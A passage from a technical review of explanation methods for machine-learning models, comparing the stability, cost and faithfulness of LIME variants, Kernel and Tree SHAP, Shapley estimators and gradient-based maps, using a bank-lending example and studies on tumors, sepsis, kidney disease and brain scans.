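| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

LIME was much less stable on the sepsis patients than on the tumor. An index of 0.26 for lists of five means that two runs typically shared only about two features. S-LIME nearly removed the disagreement, but it could use up to 10,000 copies for the tumor and 100,000 for the patients, while LIME always used 1,000. Much of the improvement must come from the extra copies, and ordinary LIME would also have been more stable with that many. S-LIME adds a reason to stop early when the features are clearly separated and to continue when they are not.

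In a test with an artificial model, LIME could not reliably separate two inputs of similar importance using 1,000 altered copies. The model was a formula with five inputs, and the two candidates for fourth place had coefficients of 5.2 and 5. LIME's Jaccard index for the top four was 0.79, which corresponds to ten runs including one of these inputs and ten including the other. S-LIME included the same one in all 20 runs.

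Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear surrogate with a few features may not suit a recurrent network, so an explanation of a sepsis warning could be the same on every run and still be wrong. S-LIME also addresses only one of the three sources of uncertainty they take from earlier work, leaving out the choice of settings and variation in the model being explained.

### BayLIME's prior knowledge

BayLIME reduces variation without additional queries by combining LIME's estimate with a prior, which is an estimate of the coefficients made beforehand. Zhao and colleagues derive this formula for the case of a single feature whose values come from a standard normal distribution:

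coefficient = [λ / (λ + αwn)] · μ₀ + [αwn / (λ + αwn)] · β.

Here μ₀ is the prior value, β is the estimate from n new copies, λ is the confidence in the prior, α is the precision of the new data, and w is the weight of each copy, assumed to be constant. The result is a weighted average of μ₀ and β, and the prior has less influence as n grows.

With λ/α = 200, w = 1 and n = 100, the prior contributes two thirds of the weight in BayLIME's result. Only the remaining third changes between runs, so the spread is a third of LIME's. But if LIME's estimates center on the correct value, 0.20, and the prior is 0.05, BayLIME's results center on 0.10, half the correct value. They would look more reliable than LIME's because they vary less. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the danger of an explanation that is "consistently and robustly bad", but answer that a prior is evidence, which nobody should discard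 without a good reason.

The source of BayLIME's prior affects which models it can explain and what access it needs. Zhao and colleagues tried three sources, including LIME's explanations of similar inputs, which require only queries to the model, and Grad-CAM, which works only on networks and requires white-box access. With 100 to 400 perturbed copies of the input, the Grad-CAM version explained image networks more faithfully than LIME, Grad-CAM or SHAP, an explainer based on Shapley values. The researchers measured faithfulness by how fast the model's confidence fell when they removed the highest-ranked regions and how fast it rose when they restored them.

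The third source was NeuralCleanse, a program that searches for backdoors. A network has a backdoor if someone has trained it to give a wrong answer when the input contains a small pattern, called a trigger. The correct explanation of that answer is therefore known: it is the trigger. The scores below measure the overlap between the trigger and the region the method highlights, where 1 is perfect.

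| Method | BadNet attack | TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

In the BadNet case, the prior missed the trigger entirely and BayLIME still did slightly better than LIME, so an inaccurate prior does not always make the results worse. NeuralCleanse may have helped by coming close to the trigger without touching it. The gains are small, and a bank cannot use the experiment to judge how good its own prior is.

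A high stability score can also mean that LIME has learned little about the model. In the experiments, as the number of copies rose, BayLIME's explanations sometimes agreed less at first and then more. With very few copies, the explanations agree because they depend almost entirely on the prior, which is the same in every run.

### Removing or planning the sample

DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019, replaces the random copies with real training records. It sorts the training data into clusters of similar records, finds the cluster closest to the input, and fits the linear surrogate to the model's outputs on the records in that cluster. Clustering the same records in the same way always gives the same clusters, so DLIME always gives the same explanation for the same input. Using real records also avoids impossible combinations, such as an applicant aged 18 with 20 years of employment.

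However, DLIME needs the training data, which the consumer group outside the bank does not have. Visani and colleagues add that it may approximate the model badly in regions with few training records. For example, a self-employed 70-year-old applicant with a high income might get an explanation based on people who are not much like them. LIME could draw more copies in such a case, but DLIME can use only the existing records. DLIME would also give the same explanation on every run, so rerunning it would not reveal the lack of suitable records.

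In Green LIME, Stadler and colleagues still query altered inputs, but choose them using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics developed for laboratories and factories where each measurement is expensive. A D-optimal design chooses the points that minimize the joint uncertainty of the coefficients for a given number of measurements. For a straight line, this means placing points toward both ends of the range, where they reveal the slope best. But LIME's kernel gives distant points little weight, so a good design balances distance against weight. Stadler and colleagues aim to get results comparable to LIME's with far fewer queries, and so with less energy. They restrict the method to tables, numerical predictions and linear surrogates.

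A design of this kind depends on the surrogate being the right type of model. A few well-placed points determine a line efficiently, but they may leave large gaps where nonlinear behavior in the model would go unnoticed. Random copies use queries less efficiently, but some of them land in places that a planned design would have skipped.

### Should an explainer always give the same answer?

Zhou and colleagues consider stability the most important property of any explainer, because users learn little about how a model works if the same method gives different results for the same model and case. Stability also matters for fairness, since two people who ask a bank the same question about the same decision should get the same answer. An applicant who spends a year reducing debts because an explanation ranked them as the most important factor has good reason to object if a second run would have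 ranked something else first. Auditors also need to be able to reproduce the explanation in the bank's files. If they can't, they cannot tell whether the difference comes from random sampling or from someone altering the record.

The advantage of randomness is that repeated runs show how much the explanation varies. The bank can run LIME 100 times and report that income came first in 93 runs and that three features took turns in fifth place. A deterministic explainer gives the same explanation every time, even when it is wrong, so repeating it provides no such information. Averaging the coefficients of ten LIME runs with 1,000 copies each is also about as precise as one run with 10,000, and it lets the bank see the spread between runs.

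LIME can meet auditors' demands and keep the benefits of randomness. A bank can choose 100 seeds in advance, run LIME with each, store the seeds, and publish the average result with its spread. Anyone with the same model, data and software can then repeat the whole calculation. The argument for deterministic methods is therefore strong when randomness goes unrecorded, but much weaker when the user has recorded and measured it.

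A large spread between runs is good evidence that an explanation is unreliable, but a small spread is only weak evidence that it is right, because the spread covers only sampling error. A poor kernel width, an unrealistic way of switching features off, or a linear surrogate for a model that is far from linear affects every run alike. For example, if LIME blacks out patches of a photograph, sampling a million copies will make the explanation very stable, but it will still describe how the network responds to black squares. Visani and colleagues likewise caution that their indices measure only whether LIME's explanations are consistent across runs.

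### The reproduction of SLICE

*SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) changes LIME in two ways for image classification. First, it removes superpixels whose coefficients keep changing sign between runs. It identifies them by their sign entropy, which is zero if the sign is always the same and highest if positive and negative are equally common. Second, it makes altered copies of the image by blurring parts of it, and adapts the amount of blur to the image. Bora and colleagues reported that SLICE was both more consistent than LIME and more faithful to the model.

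Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'*, repeated the comparison on the public photograph collections Oxford-IIIT Pets, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. They confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than plain LIME, but their fidelity results were less favorable to SLICE. LIME often scored higher on ground truth overlap, which measures how well the highlighted superpixels match the object's outline.

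This finding is evidence against the assumption that more stable explanations are generally better, but it does not prove that LIME is more faithful than SLICE. The outline shows where the cat is, but a network may recognize cats partly from the sofas they lie on. A faithful explanation of such a network would highlight the sofa and score lower as a result. SLICE's filter could also discard part of the correct explanation, because it removes superpixels whose effect changes sign. Such an effect is usually close to zero, but a real effect can also change sign in a small sample.

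Bandyopadhyay and colleagues added a test based on the model's own behavior. It uses the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the model's output as the highest-ranked regions are removed one after another. The choice of what replaces a removed region may favor one method, because blurring resembles the way SLICE makes its altered copies and a flat color resembles the way LIME does. They designed their version of the test to make the comparison fair, and they call for fairer tests of fidelity. They also propose GRID-LIME, which replaces superpixels with a regular grid. It is more stable than LIME and remains efficient, so dividing the image differently can reduce some of LIME's instability.

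How the image is divided also matters in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which evaluates LIME on scanned pages. It scores consistency, correctness and local fidelity separately, on the grounds that no single criterion captures the quality of an explanation. None of the seven ways of dividing the image designed for documents came first on every score.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five explainers on XAI-Bench, a test suite in which the correct explanations are known, and concluded that a robust evaluation requires repeating the experiments with several seeds. They also found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of explainer, and that LIME's explanations worsened especially as the number of features grew. Running LIME with more seeds would give the bank a better estimate of how much the explanations vary, but it would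 not correct an error caused by income and education rising together in the bank's data.

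## Shapley values for tree models, sampled and exact

Shapley values have an exact definition, so we can measure the error of an estimate, unlike the error of a LIME explanation of a deep network. Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, estimates Shapley values by sampling. Tree SHAP, which works only on decision trees and sums of trees, computes them without sampling. Comparing the two therefore shows how much error the sampling causes, provided that both are set up to compute the same quantity.

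### The definition and a small example

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in the 1950s as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the average rise in profit when that employee arrives, taken over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. In an explanation, features replace employees and the model's output replaces profit. For a model with d features, the value of feature i is

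φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are present. The fraction in square brackets is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

An example is the model f = x₁ + x₂·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with every absent feature set to 0. The three features can be added in six orders.

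| Order of arrival | Rise from x₁ | Rise from x₂ | Rise from x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The product x₂·x₃ stays at 0 until both features are present, so whichever is added second gets credit for the whole increase. The three averages add up to 2, the difference between the output for this input and the output for all zeros. Shapley values always add up in this way. They also give equal credit to features that play the same role, and none to a feature that never changes v.

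The difficulty is the number of sets of features, which is 8 for three features, about a million for 20, and about 10¹⁰⁰ for the 333 features of a medical dataset discussed below.

### Equal features, unequal ranks

The simplest estimator draws feature orders at random and averages each feature's rise across them. In the example, one random order gives x₂ either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 0.5. After n orders, the standard error is 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 10,000. The estimate for x₁ has no error, because x₁ adds 1 in every order. When absent features take fixed values, sampling error affects only the estimates for features whose effect depends on which others are present.

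The contributions of x₂ and x₃ add up to 1 in every order, so if the estimate for x₂ is 0.54, the estimate for x₃ is 0.46. The estimates are equal only if x₂ comes after x₃ in exactly half of the sampled orders, which happens in about 8% of runs with 100 orders. In the other 92%, the explainer ranks one of the two equal features above the other by chance.

Drawing more orders does not solve this. With 10,000 orders, the two estimates tie in fewer than 1% of runs, although the average gap between them shrinks from about 0.08 to 0.008. An applicant who sees only a ranked list of reasons, and not the two estimates, cannot tell that the gap is meaningless, even if the bank fixes the seed.

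### Kernel SHAP

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced Kernel SHAP in 2017. As Covert and Lee (2021) explain in *Improving KernelSHAP*, it relies on the fact that the Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression. The explainer works as follows:

1. Draw sets of features at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights given below.
2. For each set, keep the input's values for the features in the set, fill in the others from rows of background data, and average the model's outputs. This average estimates v(S).
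3. Fit a linear function that predicts v(S) from which features are present. Its intercept must equal v of the empty set, and its coefficients must add up to the output for the full input minus that intercept.
4. Report the coefficients as the estimated Shapley values.

The weight of a set is

μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With 10 features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five has 0.0014, about 70 times less. A set of one shows what a feature does almost alone, and a set of nine shows what the model loses without the missing feature. In the example with three features, the six sets that are neither empty nor full all have the same weight, and a regression on all six returns exactly 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

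The procedure is close to LIME's, but it uses a different weighting and adds the condition on the sum. It also needs only black-box access and some plausible background rows, but it takes many queries. A run with 1,000 sets and 100 background rows evaluates the model 100,000 times to explain one decision.

### Why trees make exact values cheap

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) presented Tree SHAP in *Explainable AI for Trees*. It uses the model's splits and leaf values instead of querying the model. Of its two versions, the interventional one, which they call Independent Tree SHAP, is easier to follow. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains why it is fast.

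Each leaf of a decision tree is a conjunction of the tests on the path to it, and the tree outputs the leaf's value if the input passes them all. A tree is therefore a sum of leaves, and a boosted model is a sum of trees. Shapley values are additive, so the explainer can compute them for each leaf separately and add the results. Only the features tested on the path to a leaf can affect it, and these are usually few.

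Compare the input with one background row at a leaf of value c. If both fail the tests on some feature, no mixture of the two can reach the leaf, and it contributes nothing. If both pass the tests on a feature, that feature makes no difference. Let V be the number of features on which only one of the two passes, and U the number on which it is the input that passes. Then

- each of the U features gets c · (U − 1)! (V − U)! / V!, and
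- each of the other V − U features gets −c · U! (V − U − 1)! / V!.

These two expressions replace the sum over all sets. Two trees can represent the earlier example for inputs of 0 and 1. In each tree, one leaf has the value 1 and the others have the value 0. The first tree's leaf of value 1 requires x₁ = 1, so U = V = 1 and x₁ gets 1. The second tree's leaf of value 1 requires x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, so U = V = 2 and each feature gets 1!·0!/2!, or 0.5. These two small calculations give the exact result.

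The computation grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the number of background rows. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and the 200 background rows that Lundberg and colleagues used, that is about 13 million steps, regardless of the number of features. The second version, path-dependent Tree SHAP, needs no background rows because it uses the training-row counts stored at each tree's nodes. Its computation grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the tree depth.

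An older shortcut, which Lundberg and colleagues call the Saabas method, also avoids sampling, but it considers the features only in the order in which the tree tests them. Suppose the second tree tests x₂ first, and the training rows are spread evenly over the four combinations of x₂ and x₃. The average output is 0.25 at the root, 0.5 after the test on x₂ and 1 after the test on x₃. The method therefore gives 0.25 to x₂ and 0.5 to x₃, although the two features play equal roles.

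### Measured run time, variability and error

Lundberg and colleagues compared Tree SHAP with Kernel SHAP and IME, an older sampling estimator, in two experiments. The first used simulated datasets of increasing size and boosted models of 1,000 trees. They ran each explainer ten times and divided the standard deviation of each feature's Shapley value by its mean. To keep this ratio constant, the two model-agnostic explainers needed samples in proportion to the number of features. Tree SHAP was thousands of times faster and gave the same values on every run.

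The second experiment used records of 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease, who made 10,745 visits. A boosted tree model predicted from the 333 features whether a patient's kidneys would fail within four years. Lundberg and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the exact values given by interventional Tree SHAP. This error fell slowly as the number of model evaluations increased. They called an estimate precise if its standard deviation across runs was below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's effect. Reaching this precision for the whole dataset would have taken 1.8 days of processor time. Interaction values, which assign credit to pairs of features, would have taken 3.3 years.

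The comparison favored the general explainers, because the reported times cover only model evaluations and each estimate used a single background row, which speeds up convergence. Still, if the 1.8 days covers every visit, it works out to about 14 seconds per visit, so a bank could compute a precise Kernel SHAP explanation of one disputed refusal. The method becomes too slow when a bank wants to explain every decision or monitor a model continuously.

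Covert and Lee explained one prediction of a census income model 250 times and split the mean squared error into variance, which measures how much the runs differ from each other, and squared bias, which measures how far their average is from the truth. Nearly all of the error was variance. They also built a provably unbiased version of Kernel SHAP, but its variance was much higher, so they recommend the original. The variance falls in proportion to 1/n, so the standard error falls in proportion to 1/√n, as in the example, where it is 0.5/√n.

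This makes the spread between runs more informative for Kernel SHAP than for LIME. If bias is negligible, a small spread means the estimates are close to the true Shapley values. Covert and Lee use the estimated variance to decide when to stop sampling, to forecast how many more samples a user needs, and to attach an uncertainty to each value. They also found that paired sampling, which evaluates every sampled set together with its complement, improves the estimates with little extra computation. The equivalent for random orders is to use each order together with its reverse. In the example, x₂ gets 0 from one order and 1 from its reverse, so a single pair gives exactly 0.5.

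### What counts as an absent feature

So far, an absent feature has taken the value 0 or a value from a background row. Other choices are possible, and SHAP explainers differ in which one they use. Each choice changes v(S) and so defines a different set of Shapley values. An explainer can therefore be exact for one set and wrong for another.

Shapley values computed against a single baseline can depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with a feature for gender. With a baseline of zeros, a man's gender gets a value of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. Averaging over many background rows avoids this arbitrary reference point, but one must then decide which rows to use when features are correlated.

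Suppose the bank's model approves an applicant (output 1) only if they have both a high income and a degree. Among past applicants, 40% have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a high income and 10% have only a degree. When the model approves an applicant who has both, how much of the approval is due to each feature?

With both features absent, v is 0.4, the overall approval rate, and with both present it is 1. The treatments differ when only one is present:

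- **Interventional:** keep the applicant's high income and draw the degree from all past applicants, half of whom have one. The result is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 if only the degree is present.
- **Conditional:** draw the degree only from applicants with a high income, 80% of whom have one. The result is 0.8, and again it is the same for the other feature.
- **Path-dependent:** follow the tree, and at a split on an absent feature, average the two branches by their counts of training rows. If the tree tests income first, a known income leads to the high-income branch, where 80% have a degree, so the result is 0.8. If only the degree is known, the tree averages over the income split at the root, where half of the rows go each way, and the result is 0.5.

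| Treatment of absent features | Value of income | Value of degree |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests income first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests the degree first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The two trees make the same decision for every possible applicant, but path-dependent Tree SHAP reverses the feature ranking between them on every run, with no sampling error. Kernel SHAP would give each feature about 0.30 for either tree, and more samples would only make its disagreement with path-dependent Tree SHAP clearer.

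Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the lender Discover Financial Services, constructed a similar pair of trees in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023). They note that US law requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. An explainer whose top factor depends on the tree's layout is a poor basis for such a notice. The paper also shows that the path-dependent values match neither the interventional nor the conditional ones, even with very large datasets. This corrects *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), in which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues list this version of Tree SHAP as computing conditional values. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues prove the same inconsistency for correlated features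 and point out that XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for boosted trees, use the path-dependent version.

Interventional and conditional values agree in the example because the two features are symmetric. Sarpong and Commey state that the two definitions generally agree only when the features are independent. If the model used only income, interventional values would give 0.5 to income and 0 to the degree. Conditional values would give 0.35 to income and 0.15 to the degree, because knowing that someone has a degree makes a high income more likely.

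Whether interventional or conditional values are better depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know what the model computes needs the interventional values, since the model ignores the degree. An auditor looking for a feature that stands in for race or sex may prefer the conditional values, which give credit to correlated features. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Conditional values require a model of how all the features depend on each other, and adding a duplicate column changes them. Interventional values rely on the model's outputs for feature combinations that never occur, a weakness LIME shares. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that the owner of a discriminatory model can exploit this weakness by making the model behave fairly on the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP submits.

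Interventional Tree SHAP is also partly random if the user draws the background rows at random. Filom and colleagues note that the mean squared error typically falls in inverse proportion to the number of rows, while the running time rises with it. According to Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, the standard SHAP program uses at most 100 rows, so its results can be exact for those 100 people but only approximate for all the bank's applicants. Their algorithm, FastPD, goes through the background data once and stores the results in the tree. The computation it needs grows with the number of background rows plus the number of decisions explained, instead of with their product, so it can practically use far more of the training data. Filom and colleagues achieve something similar for CatBoost, a program whose trees apply the same test across each level, by computing the values for every leaf in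 advance and looking them up later.

### Better estimates for other models

Neural networks and most other models have no equivalent of Tree SHAP, and people outside the bank can't use it even on tree models. Much recent work therefore focuses on getting more accuracy from a given number of queries.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) improves the choice of sets by using leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the result. For the regression behind Kernel SHAP, this means picking a set size uniformly at random and then a random set of that size. With 10 features, the new method, Leverage SHAP, picks a set of one or nine 22% of the time, compared with 39% for Kernel SHAP. In the paper's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the standard SHAP program. It is also guaranteed to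 produce a fit close to the best possible one with on the order of d·log d evaluations, where d is the number of features. Kernel SHAP had no comparable guarantee until later work supplied one.

Control variates reduce the error by measuring it on an easier problem. In *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) approximate the model near the input with a simple formula whose Shapley values they can calculate exactly or nearly so. They then estimate Shapley values for both the model and the formula from the same random sets. Suppose the formula's estimate is 0.44 but its correct value is 0.40. The same sets probably make the model's estimate too high as well, so the method lowers it, say from 0.55 to 0.51. If the two estimates have a correlation of ρ, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² of its former level, so a correlation of 0.95 removes about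 90%. Goldwasser and Hooker observed reductions of up to 90%, and the rankings became noticeably more consistent. For random forests, which have no useful gradients, they built the formula from extra queries, so the method remains general.

A third approach uses trees to explain models that are not trees. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a boosted tree model to the sampled values of v(S) and compute the exact Shapley values of the trees. They then estimate the Shapley values of the trees' errors and add them to correct the result. On eight datasets, the method's error was up to 11 times lower than that of sampling random orders, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few samples, the trees fit badly and the method does worse than Kernel SHAP.

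The correction step matters because the Shapley values of a surrogate are not those of the model. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) omits such a step. Its method fits a tensor network, a compact formula built from small linked tables of numbers, and computes exact Shapley values for that network. It runs 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling at comparable accuracy, but *QuadraSHAP* (2026) points out that the values are exact only for the fitted network. Any mismatch between the network and the original model remains in the explanation.

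Exact methods now exist for more kinds of model. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) lists linear models, Gaussian processes, graph neural networks and several others besides trees. Its own method computes exact values for causal models, which specify how variables such as education and income affect each other. There, v(S) is the expected outcome if someone set the features in S to the given values, so a change in education also changes the expected income. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) covers support vector machines and related models that compare an input with stored examples, one feature at a time, and multiply the results. It removes a feature by replacing its factor with 1, which needs no background data. Neither of these methods computes the quantity that Kernel SHAP estimates.

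### How SHAP rankings change in practice

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show how often the ranking changes. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins with an applicant whom a neural network confidently classifies as a bad credit risk. In one run, the top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run on the same model and applicant, the top three were entirely different: savings, the checking account and credit history.

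They then ran Kernel SHAP five times per decision on four datasets, each time with a new random sample of 100 background rows, a size common in the SHAP program's tutorials. Results were least stable on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset that describes borrowers using 10 features. For a transformer network, two runs disagreed on the most important feature in 43% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in 96 to 97% of runs. Ten features form only 1,024 sets, and the researchers allowed that many, so the background rows probably caused most of the changes on the credit data.

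The usual measure of stability, the distance between the two lists of values, did not detect the problem. It almost never exceeded the level that Hwang and colleagues had set as a reference for random explanations. Features with nearly equal values, like x₂ and x₃, can swap ranks without changing that distance much. High confidence in the prediction did not ensure a stable explanation.

A common remedy is to replace the random rows with cluster centers found by the K-Means algorithm. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but it also changed the quantity being estimated. For a decision tree trained on the credit data, Hwang and colleagues compared each top-three list with one based on the full training data. The lists differed by more than the study's reference level in 89% of cases with K-Means and 6% with random rows, so the random rows gave less stable explanations that were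 much closer to the intended one. A bank with a tree model could avoid this trade-off by computing interventional values from all of its training data.

Feature rankings for a whole model seem to be steadier than those for single decisions. *φ-Table* (2025) ranked features by their average importance over 50, 100 or 300 explained cases, and compared the results with a ranking from up to 600. The ranking was already stable with the smaller samples. This does not contradict Hwang and colleagues, because averaging partly cancels the errors in individual explanations. A refused applicant receives only one explanation, so averaging does not reduce its error.

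Retraining the model can also change the explanations, and no explainer can prevent this. Hwang and colleagues found that a new training seed generally changed the explanations more than a new background sample did on their smaller datasets, but less on the larger ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examined 50 models trained on the breast tumor measurements that Zhou and colleagues used to test LIME. Worst perimeter and worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons, which is close to chance. Each ranking correctly described its own model, but the order of these two features depended on the training run, so a single ranking is not evidence of which one matters more in tumors.

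How stable tree models look under retraining depends on how many of the top-ranked features are compared. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training seeds. Over the full ranking, a linear model was the most consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, against 0.76 to 0.79 for two tree ensembles, whose many unimportant features often changed places. For the top five features, the tree ensembles were the most consistent, with average Jaccard indices of 0.80 and 0.76, against 0.38 for a neural network. Between different types of model, the average index was 0.44, or about three shared features out of five.

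## Gradient maps and masked inputs on images, brain scans and DNA

Neural networks have no counterpart to Tree SHAP's leaf-by-leaf calculation, but they have gradients, which engineers already compute during training. An explainer with white-box access can reuse these gradients, while one without it has to mask or alter the input and query the network again. Researchers have compared the two approaches on photographs, brain scans and DNA sequences.

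### How four explainers work

The simplest gradient map shows the gradient of an output, such as the score for "dog", with respect to each pixel. Galinkin describes two weaknesses: the maps are noisy, because gradients fluctuate between nearly identical images, and they can miss an important feature if small changes to it no longer affect the output. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although removing the feature by setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

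Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, solves the second problem by averaging gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The features' scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline to the input. For the earlier model x₁ + x₂·x₃, a baseline of zeros gives scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which are also the Shapley values. In practice, a program averages the gradient at a fixed number of points, such as 50, and needs more points if the scores do not add up to the change in output.

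SmoothGrad deals with the noise. It adds random noise to n copies of the input and averages their gradients:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εⱼ).

Grad-CAM uses one layer inside the network. In a convolutional network, a layer produces a stack of activation maps Aₖ, each of which responds to some pattern at different places in the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the output with respect to each map, averages it over all positions to get a weight wₖ, and combines the maps:

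map = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ).

The standard choice is the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, that layer has only 7 × 7 positions for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so the enlarged map is blurry.

RISE needs only outputs. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel u the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

score(u) = (1/Np) Σ f(x ⊙ Mⱼ) · Mⱼ(u).

Here Mⱼ(u) is 1 if mask j keeps the pixel and 0 if it hides it, x ⊙ Mⱼ is the masked image, N is the number of masks and p is the probability that a mask keeps a pixel. Unlike LIME, RISE fits no surrogate, so a poor linear fit cannot distort the result. It is still subject to sampling error and still relies on unrealistic inputs, as LIME does.

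The table uses the earlier example of 10 milliseconds for a forward pass and 20 for a backward pass. The numbers of copies, points and masks are illustrative.

| Explainer | Access | Random | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients of one layer | No | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.03 s |
| SmoothGrad, 20 copies | Gradients | Yes | 20 forward, 20 backward | 0.6 s |
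| Integrated Gradients, 50 points | Gradients | No | 50 forward, 50 backward | 1.5 s |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | Outputs only | Yes | 4,000 forward | 40 s |

### The case for using gradients

A gradient is the exact derivative of the function the network computes, whereas LIME's coefficients describe a surrogate. One backward pass gives the derivative for every input value. A brain scan of 182 × 218 × 182 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) has 7.2 million values. Altering each value separately would take as many queries, or about 20 hours at 10 milliseconds each. Model-agnostic explainers avoid this by grouping pixels into patches, but then the explanation can be no finer than the patches.

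Plain gradients, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients also need no random sampling. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM use only the real input, so they avoid the black squares that led ResNet-50 to predict crossword puzzles. Integrated Gradients only partly avoids unnatural inputs, because when it starts from a black image it also runs the network on unnaturally dark versions of the photograph.

Using gradients saves time but not always memory, because a backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass. Gu, Wang and colleagues measured memory use on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026). Two explainers that use the network's internals needed 27 and 35 gigabytes, while a search that only queried the model needed 7. Memory-saving settings reduced the first two figures to 16 and 18.

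### Models that gradients do not fit

Gradient methods require a differentiable model. The output of the bank's boosted trees changes only at the thresholds where the trees split, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated Gradients would give every feature a score of zero, even if the applicant's income had decided the outcome. Gradients are also unavailable to anyone who can only query the model.

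An explainer designed for one network architecture may need changes for another. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested 17 explainers on convolutional networks and transformers in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needed different rules for the two. Only one of its rules worked on transformers, and there it broke the method's principle that relevance scores keep the same total from layer to layer. Grad-CAM and its relatives changed rank between architectures more than most explainers did, perhaps because the last layers of different networks represent different things. Three other explainers use a transformer's attention weights, so they can't explain a convolutional network.

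### One input, several deterministic maps

A deterministic map still depends on the user's settings. For Integrated Gradients, the main one is the baseline. In the example of x₁ + x₂·x₃, changing the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1) changes the scores from 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, 1 and 0. Both sets add up to 2, so comparing the sums can't show which baseline is better. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, even if the network recognizes a cat by its black fur.

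Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, averages over many baselines drawn from the data, much as SHAP averages over background rows. Its results can vary from run to run, as SHAP's can when the rows are chosen at random.

For Grad-CAM the main choice is the layer. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, tested how much this choice matters on about 45,000 brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Their networks predicted measurements of single brain structures, such as the volume of the hippocampus. Brain structures tend to change together with age, so a network trained on the raw measurements could estimate the hippocampus from the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities. To know which structure a correct explanation should highlight, the researchers removed the variation that each measurement shared with the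 rest of the brain and trained networks to predict the remainder.

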